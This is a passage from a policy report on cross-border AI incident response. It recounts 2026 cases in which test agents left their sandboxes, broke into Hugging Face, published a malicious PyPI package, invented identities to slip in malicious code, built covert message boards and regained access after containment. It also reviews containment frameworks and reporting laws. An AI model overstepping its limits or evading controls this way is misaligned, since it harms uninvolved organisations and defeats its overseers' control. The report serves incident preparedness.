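Anthropic does not name the authorities, the targets or the countries. It also does not say how many of the 30 organisations were warned, or on which day, so outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign government heard from Anthropic, Washington or the newspapers. Even two US senators, Hassan and Ernst, had to write to the National Cyber Director to ask whether the attackers had hit government agencies or contractors and whether the office knew of similar cases. In a letter of 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) could only describe what Anthropic had "reportedly" done in the ten days.

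At a House hearing in December, Anthropic's Logan Graham said the attackers had not compromised the model's code or hacked the company, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. This was therefore a case of misuse, like RAND's FlowGPT scenario, rather than one in which Claude pursued an aim of its own.

Each target's own logs would probably have shown a single break-in. Anthropic could connect the break-ins because the requests all passed through its service. But it saw only what the group did with Claude, and it found signs that the operators had handed their access to other teams. Banning an account stops the automated work but does not lock out an intruder who already has a valid password, so the organisations the group had entered still needed their own security teams to remove the intruders.

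### Models that broke out of tests

The best-documented case of misbehaving AI began in a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no direct internet access. The models got online through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and copied four private code repositories.

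Neither company had the full story for more than a week:

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into its systems | Has not noticed |
| 16 | Publishes an account of the attack, without knowing which model was behind it | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about odd activity on its own network and starts stopping the tests |
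| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored, and connects the two incidents |
| 21 | | Tells the public |
| 23 | | Reports that it has shut down the main models involved and locked their files |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents that were meant to work separately communicating through a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to the same series of tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

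This resembles the gas incident in Cyber Europe 2024, where an authority could have a report without asking who else the incident affected. OpenAI's staff had the facts but treated them as a local technical problem.

A British case went better after discovery. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to get it approved. One agent signed off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

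The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, though the agents had begun acting earlier. It promptly brought in Britain's cyber authorities, the code-hosting site GitHub, the two developers and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. This is a good example to follow in a cross-border response, since a British agency was running American models that acted on people elsewhere. Coordination was also easy, because the institute ran the test, held the records and was on good terms with everyone it called.

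Anthropic discovered its own cases only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. So at least one break-in probably went unreported for about three months.

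Other cases are less well documented. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused another unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents took over a dormant German website in spring 2026 and used it to exchange messages.

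### Tampered software and borrowed access

One of Anthropic's three incidents was an attack on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs automatically download. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. None of these organisations had any connection to the test.

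Attackers have also reached AI developers this way. By tampering with TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites, they got into two OpenAI employees' devices but not customer data, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced credentials, temporarily restricted deployments and hired outside investigators. In April 2026 there were reports that unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a supplier. Anthropic was investigating and had seen no sign that its core systems were affected, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026).

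In both cases, no one stole the model's weights, the files that make up the trained system. Such a theft would be much more serious because the thief could run the model without an account that the developer could ban.

Cyber exercises prepare people best for compromised AI systems, but the serious, well-documented cases of 2026 mostly involve systems that misbehaved without an attacker. The record is skewed towards such cases because developers and testers can find misbehaviour in their own logs, while a competent thief would try to leave no trace. Still, an exercise that covered only break-ins by people would have missed most of the known incidents in the summer of 2026.

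### What responders would find unfamiliar

Whoever runs the model holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, but it could not tell which model had taken them. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages to each other. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details a few days after the disclosure, and that the company would not say when it would provide them. By 29 July, according to Fortune, Hugging Face had published a 23-page technical account with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its own announcement. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

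In August, 22 members of Congress asked Anthropic for its logs, timelines and escalation procedures, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. Developers have some good reasons to withhold logs, which can identify victims and describe working attacks. But a foreign CSIRT would have less leverage than Congress, and would need the information within hours. Thailand's national team cited a trade news site as the source for its bulletin on the Hugging Face case (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*). The team may have had other channels, but the bulletin suggests that most countries would have little direct access to the evidence.

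Sometimes no organisation can see both what an AI system did and the harm that resulted. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in a test of ten incidents. For example, the developer can see that its model sent a command to an unfamiliar address, and the hospital at that address can see that its database is behaving strangely.

Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker, a fault or the system's own conduct caused an AI incident. In its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face considered whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. Both explanations imply a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement. The incident actually came from a test at a company whose products Hugging Face knew well.

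Even with all the logs, people can disagree about whether an AI incident was a fault or misconduct. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. That explains how Claude reached the internet, but not everything it did next. In all four runs of one test, an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. The members of Congress also questioned whether a model's written reasoning is good enough evidence of why it acted. It seems fairest to call this both a fault and misconduct.

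AI incidents and ordinary break-ins need different remedies. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of the service that supplied software to the tests. They took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths, which is a sound response to a break-in. But the models still had the same tendencies, so when testing resumed on 7 July, agents found another way onto the internet and built a new message board by the next day.

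Switching off an AI system can stop services that people depend on, although none of these cases fully tested this. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was an internal prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI could lock it away, though this slowed research. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products and said the commercial version had safeguards that the test version lacked. In the espionage campaign, banning particular accounts did not interrupt service for other users.

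If the three ports' inspection software misbehaved, banning an account would not help, because the ports themselves would be the customers. Switching the software off would leave staff to inspect containers by hand while ships waited. An official who had not worked out beforehand how many containers staff could inspect that way would be reluctant to order the shutdown.

Responders lose most of these options when the model is open-weight, as they did in RAND's FlowGPT exercise. There are also no central logs, so the developer may know no more than the victim. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those in the July incident. Responders would then have to concentrate on protecting likely targets and finding the machines running the copies.

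Responders' tools may run on AI, possibly on the model under suspicion. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign. Claude had exaggerated its findings when the attackers used it, so investigators would be wise to check its conclusions.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem when it tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack log. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and did in hours what it would normally expect to take days. Open-weight models are impossible to recall once released, but their openness also made GLM-5.2 available to the defenders. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users, but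 a CSIRT would need such access before an attack.

### What ordinary cyber response still covers

Much of the work was familiar. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and told the police, as a company would after a break-in by people. The espionage group mostly used standard open-source hacking tools, and MITRE has listed the campaign alongside conventional ones in its widely used catalogue of attack techniques. In Anthropic's tests, Claude got in through weak passwords and systems that required no password. The Thai bulletin also gave conventional advice, recommending strong authentication, lists of approved addresses and limits on outgoing connections.

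A CSIRT can therefore start containing an attack before settling whether a human or a machine is behind it. The contact lists and technical drills of existing cyber exercises remain useful, as does practice in replacing credentials quickly.

Exercises need to give speed more attention. Anthropic reports that in the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An exercise held in office hours, with every player at a desk, would not reveal a weakness in weekend alerting.

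Ordinary incident response also protects only the organisation that carries it out. By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the intruder and warned its users. The agents kept running inside OpenAI for another three days, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. To stop them at the source, somebody had to identify the developer, and Hugging Face didn't know whom to call.

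### Options for containing an AI system

Some researchers have begun to plan for incidents that ordinary response cannot handle. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the most extreme, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. The response begins with containment, which stops the system from operating freely by acting on what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation then removes the threat, which must happen before anyone lifts the containment measures. Recovery follows.

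Gruetzemacher recommends different measures depending on the cause. For an accidental loss of control, such as when many AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, officials would use circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. An adversarial system, which intentionally undermines human control, can adapt to a fixed rule, so officials would instead take increasingly drastic steps, each with proper authorisation.

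| Severity | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalating steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Middle | Emergency shutdown orders, separating parts of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help |
| Highest | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down critical infrastructure, despite severe harm to the public |

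The incidents of 2025 and 2026 belong in the top row at most, since the companies regained control within days of noticing a problem, but they still support the point about neutralisation. OpenAI's repairs on 5 July contained the problem without neutralising it, and the agents were back online three days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier model would not have removed those keys and code.

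The cases fit the division between accidental and adversarial less well. OpenAI's agents deliberately worked around its controls, but they did so to pass a test, and the company found no person behind them. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases will overlap. This overlap favours using circuit-breakers early, because an automatic stop doesn't require anyone to establish a motive first. A rule that ended any test whose agents reached the internet without permission might have stopped OpenAI's test in May.

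Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and argues that a response should work even when these work badly. The real cases suggest that this is a mistake, at least for smaller incidents. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found suspicious records, but by then the earliest incident was about three months old. OpenAI began stopping its tests soon after the alert on 19 July, which came 11 days after the agents got online. A catastrophic loss of control might be easier to notice, as Gruetzemacher suggests, but governments would much rather catch one while it is small.

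RAND's work is more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI in June, when staff who had seen the evidence did not get it to people who understood what it meant. Gruetzemacher summarises two of RAND's 2025 reports on preparing for a loss of control. Somani and colleagues emphasise the readiness of organisations and coordination among everyone involved, while Boudreaux and colleagues concentrate on the institutions and governance that a response would need. This kind of preparation is also cheaper than planning to cut off a country's power, and useful in far more situations.

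*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. They ranked AI incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, and the sharing of information and incident reports second for importance. The rankings are opinions, and some of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and supplied the environment in Anthropic's three incidents. The researchers disclosed the conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

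The options become much harder to use across borders. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential when a system is spread over several countries, because otherwise one government would have to violate another's sovereignty. The framework does not specify how governments would agree to coordinate. In the port example, each of the three governments could tell its own port to stop using the inspection software. If the developer were based in only one of the three countries, the other two governments would probably have to ask that country's government or the company to switch the system off everywhere.

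## Who must be told about a cross-border AI incident, and when

A government can ask a foreign developer to switch off an AI system only once it knows that something has gone wrong. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents, and the EU's cyber rules cover others. An exercise would have to test whether people can follow these rules under pressure. It would also run into a gap in the AI laws, which set deadlines for reporting to an authority in Brussels or an American state capital but don't require developers to warn governments anywhere else.

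### The deadlines

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
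| | | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers, to the state | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developers, to the state | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Operators of essential services, to the national CSIRT or cyber authority | A significant cyber incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month |

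The AI Act sets no number of days, so the code of practice sets them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show another way that they meet the Act's duties. It also describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A Chinese "level two" has no agreed equivalent in Brussels or California, so officials passing on a warning would have to describe the incident instead of quoting its level.

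The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the inspection software in the port example counted as high-risk, its supplier would probably not have to report incidents under that rule until the postponed duties apply.

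In the United States, SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53's ordinary reporting deadline is 15 days, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time as New York's.

NIS2 has the shortest general deadline and is the only rule in the table that deals directly with other countries. Under Article 23, the operator must say in its first warning whether the incident could affect other countries, and the authority must inform other affected member states. During Cyber Europe 2024, observers saw no clear evidence that staff asked about effects abroad. That exercise took place four months before the deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, and some governments have been slow to do so. It is therefore unclear how many duty officers now ask.

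For the three ports, NIS2 would be more useful than any of the AI laws. If a smuggler had altered the software, each port would have an ordinary cyber incident to report. If the software was misbehaving without having been tampered with, a port could still argue that false inspection records damage the integrity of its data, which is part of the directive's definition of an incident. The port would also have to judge the incident significant. A duty officer who thinks of incidents as break-ins might not consider reporting this second kind.

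### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting laws

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of the AI laws so far, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it to anyone.

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore examines the fourth, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

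OpenAI's agents might meet the first condition, though they may just have used every means available to solve the task. They arguably meet the second, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was small. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach was arguably not reportable. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, states more firmly that SB 53 did not cover it, and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake.

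Arnold and Llerena's best argument is that a report is supposed to give officials a reason to investigate, but it usually takes an investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident points to a larger danger. Even a compulsory report needs to contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, the state sued the company under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint, described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly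 available information" and some redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In Europe the dispute is over an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, takes the opposite view in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. That argument is reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is less clear that the reporting duty extends to the unreleased prototype, which did most of the damage.

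OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It later filed another report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. The agents used the site for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, The Next Web reports. The Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when it was sent, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

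A reporting deadline cannot start to run until the developer knows that its model is involved, and others may discover the incident first, as outside researchers did with the wiki takeover. If the deadlines in the Hugging Face case had started to run on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, the code's five days on 25 July and SB 53's 15 days on 4 August. The agents had entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so even the 72-hour limit would have allowed OpenAI to report the break-in 12 days after it happened.

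EU regulators may soon settle how far the Act reaches. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month it first used its new powers, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while lawyers contested the Act's reach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal proceedings within weeks.

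### A stress test of the triggers

Laws written before these incidents were bound to miss some of them. Gomez and colleagues tried to work out which triggers would do better. They drew up eight criteria, borrowing from rules on health, finance, aviation and cybersecurity, and applied them to ten real or alleged incidents. In plain words, the criteria ask:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this area, such as military use?
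3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone copy its weights without permission, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
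8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident ends in one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The espionage campaign run through Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns using AI; Russian websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
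| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an obvious role, such as the espionage campaign, and were less reliable when harm built up slowly. Grok's users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. No single image would justify contacting another government, but the fourth criterion allows officials to judge the images together. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached severity level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any single category of harm, so escalating them seems to have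 depended on the researchers' view of the combined damage.

Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They accept that other assessors might decide differently, and suggest tabletop exercises with a wider group as the next test. Ten incidents are enough to expose faults in a rule but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

The argument about stolen weights does not depend on the sample. When someone copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the copying, but the harm may come months later, in a hospital or bank that has never heard of the theft. A law that requires a report only after confirmed harm will therefore tend to miss the theft. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm to have already occurred.

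With an early warning, other countries could watch for copies of the stolen model and warn likely targets before the thief learned to use it. The EU code is better than the laws on this point because its five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of weights. But a thief can copy the files again in hours, so five days is still a long time.

Harm thresholds cause a similar problem. A breach that affected 10,000 people could fall well below SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two or more member states. They also require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. Such a rule would have helped the officials in RAND Europe's tabletops, who struggled to say when many small AI-enabled attacks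 add up to a national crisis.

For ongoing harm, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. That seems right in principle, but it needs agreed definitions and steady data from developers, and neither exists yet.

### Diseases that governments must always report

Gomez and colleagues based the idea of escalating without confirmed harm on the International Health Regulations, under which countries report outbreaks to the WHO. A government must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza.

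For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Each country also keeps a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time.

A government must report an outbreak whether its cause is natural, accidental or deliberate, and Gomez and colleagues also leave intent out of their criteria. This suits AI incidents because in the first days victims often cannot tell whether a system has been compromised or is misbehaving on its own.

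Writing the list is harder. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a single case is always extraordinary, and a laboratory can confirm it. Theft of a leading model's weights is similar because it should be rare and is very difficult to undo. "Loss of control" is much less like smallpox. If California's figure is right, a rule that escalated every loss of control straight to the international level would have produced more than 80 calls from one company's testing alone, and officials would soon stop treating them as urgent. A workable list would probably need a narrower entry, such as a model that has reached systems outside its developer's control, with other losses of control triggering only an alert.

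The health regulations also rely on the WHO to receive reports and pass on warnings, and no organisation has that job for AI. The regulations carry no penalties, and a country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and trade. AI developers have a similar reason to stay quiet. The EU code tries to reduce this reluctance by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and aviation investigators study near misses under a similar no-blame rule.

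### Channels between governments

Without a WHO for AI, a warning has to travel through whatever contacts already exist.

| Channel | Used in a real AI incident? | Rehearsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers to the EU's AI Office | Yes, OpenAI has filed reports | No public record |
| AI safety and security institutes | Yes, between Britain and the United States | No public record |
| Cyber agencies and CSIRTs | Yes, at least within countries | Often, but mostly for ordinary cyberattacks |
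| US-China incident channel | No public record | No public record |

AI safety and security institutes such as Britain's have the best technical contacts. When the UK institute's test agents acted against real organisations, it quickly called its American counterpart and both developers. Chatham House, the London think tank, wants to build on such contacts by giving the institutes' international network a formal role in crises, including teams of experts who can be sent to help. It notes that the institutes already run joint tests and have agreements with leading developers.

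Chatham House's proposal for joint testing is sensible, but such tests are slow and planned in advance, so they do not show that anyone would answer an urgent call outside working hours. Chatham House also suggests starting with allied countries that already share intelligence, which is realistic but would leave out China.

Cyber agencies have people on call, and drills have tested whether messages reach them. But the messages may arrive without the technical details, as they did in Cyber Storm IX.

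Confidentiality law may be less of an obstacle to sharing incident reports than officials assume. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Some American state laws, however, restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. The US federal government might therefore get a report more easily from the EU than from an American state.

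In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Players in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for something like it. Neither government seems to have published who staffs the channel or which incidents should be reported through it. Chatham House compares back channels of this kind to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Staff can test a hotline fairly easily by sending a message and timing the reply, but a reply would not show that either government would admit that one of its own companies had lost a model.

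Chatham House also proposes that governments agree on the scope and main obligations of an emergency protocol before a crisis, leave some parts adjustable, and choose existing bodies to enforce it. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as AI-enabled design of biological weapons, would activate the protocol. Its example of drafting early is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a draft ready years before an agreement was politically possible.

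That example supports preparing a draft in advance, but it took place over years, with no emergency under way. The Manchester casualty plan is a closer case because hospitals used a draft within hours, but they had rehearsed it first. An unrehearsed protocol may be of little help, and Chatham House accepts that using a protocol will still depend on political will.

Some protocols would not require a treaty and would at least let officials know whom to call. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

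Many countries would have little to send through any of these channels. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Governments that cannot examine the model

Even a government that is warned promptly depends on the developer's account of what its model can do. In 2026 the EU found that such an account can be hard to check.

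That spring, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and US agencies access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. European institutions got no access. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argued in an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that this was rational. She reasoned that releasing Mythos on the European market would have triggered duties under the AI Act, and that Washington did not fully trust its allies with such a model. Britain was better placed because its institute had secure testing facilities and a 2024 agreement with the United States. Ilves infers Anthropic's motives from its incentives, so her piece is weak evidence of what the company was thinking, but Britain's position did differ from that of the European institutions.

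In early June the EU negotiated access to the next version, Mythos 5, for ENISA. Anthropic also released a less powerful model, Fable 5, to the public. Researchers then showed that carefully written prompts could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished export control directive. Anthropic said the directive required it to suspend access to both models for everyone who was not a US national. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it disabled both models for all users, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

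The European Commission responded that the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 on 30 June, but only for approved US agencies and its original partners. Fable 5 returned the next day. ENISA had access by 10 September, three months after the original partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

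This is the closest case so far to an emergency shutdown of a commercial AI model with effects in many countries. One government gave the order, one company carried it out, and users in other countries lost the model for more than two weeks. The reason for the order may have been weaker than it first appeared, because Anthropic's own tests later found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. A European agency without access could not have checked that claim in June, or used evidence to argue that the order was unnecessary.

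The German Marshall Fund recommends a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes. The group might prevent some of them, but one that meets every few months would not have helped in the days between the directive and the shutdown. Allied cyber agencies would have needed a few hours' notice to find out which of their defenders relied on the two models.

Since August, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to leading models, although its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Most governments have neither this power nor agreements like Britain's.

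Investigators need more than access to a model. Access would let them check whether the model can do what a developer says, or repeat a suspicious action under controlled conditions. It would not have identified the intruder at Hugging Face, where the main model was unreleased and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

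## A redesigned exercise for a cross-border AI incident, worked through

This section proposes a new exercise that governments can use to find out, before an incident, how long evidence they need from a foreign developer would take to reach them. Nobody has run it, and its hours, targets and deadlines are assumptions except where they come from a named source or a law.

This 24-hour command-post exercise is based on the port example, with all three countries in the EU and an AI agent as the shared inspection software. The developer, which has the logs, is based in country A. Customs officers in country B are the first to notice that something is wrong, so B has the first evidence of harm. The cloud provider that runs the agent, and can switch off the computers, is based in country C.

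Only the agent and its logs are fictional. A, B and C stand for real countries, whose teams use their own plans, laws and phone numbers.

The eight teams are the three ports, the three national CSIRTs, the developer and the cloud provider. An official who could order a shutdown sits with each CSIRT, so the technical and political sides have to work at the same time. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) describes a French project that tried this on a small scale, with 28 exercises in which a strategic unit and a technical unit handled the same attack. The crisis teams had two to 30 people.

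The exercise can be small. ENISA's *Player Guide Cyber Europe 2026* gives the minimum team as one coordinator, one analyst and one press officer. Eight such teams and the three officials come to 27 people.

### Two causes, one set of symptoms

The exercise has two versions, one for each kind of failure in the port example. In one, a smuggler has tampered with the agent's model, and in the other, the agent is falsifying records on its own.

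| | Tampered model | Agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| What the ports see | Unopened containers with inspection records | The same |
| What the cloud provider sees | The agent's account sends data to an unfamiliar server | The same |
| What only the developer can find | A login from an unknown device 11 days ago, followed by a change to the model file | An unchanged model file, and a log of the agent editing records and opening a second account |
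| Remedy that works | Lock out the intruder and restore a clean copy | Remove the agent's power to edit records and close both accounts |
| Remedy that fails | Close the second account and leave the stolen password working | Restore a clean copy |

Ideally each organisation would draw two teams from its on-call list, and a lottery would decide which version each team plays, in separate rooms. That takes 54 people. An organisation that can't spare them could play one version now and the other later. Players should not know that there are two versions, or they will try to guess which one they are in.

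The simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* is a partial precedent. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, then added signs of foreign interference. Its players took roles in the US national security system, so it could show how American departments handle the ambiguity, but probably not whether another government would help resolve it.

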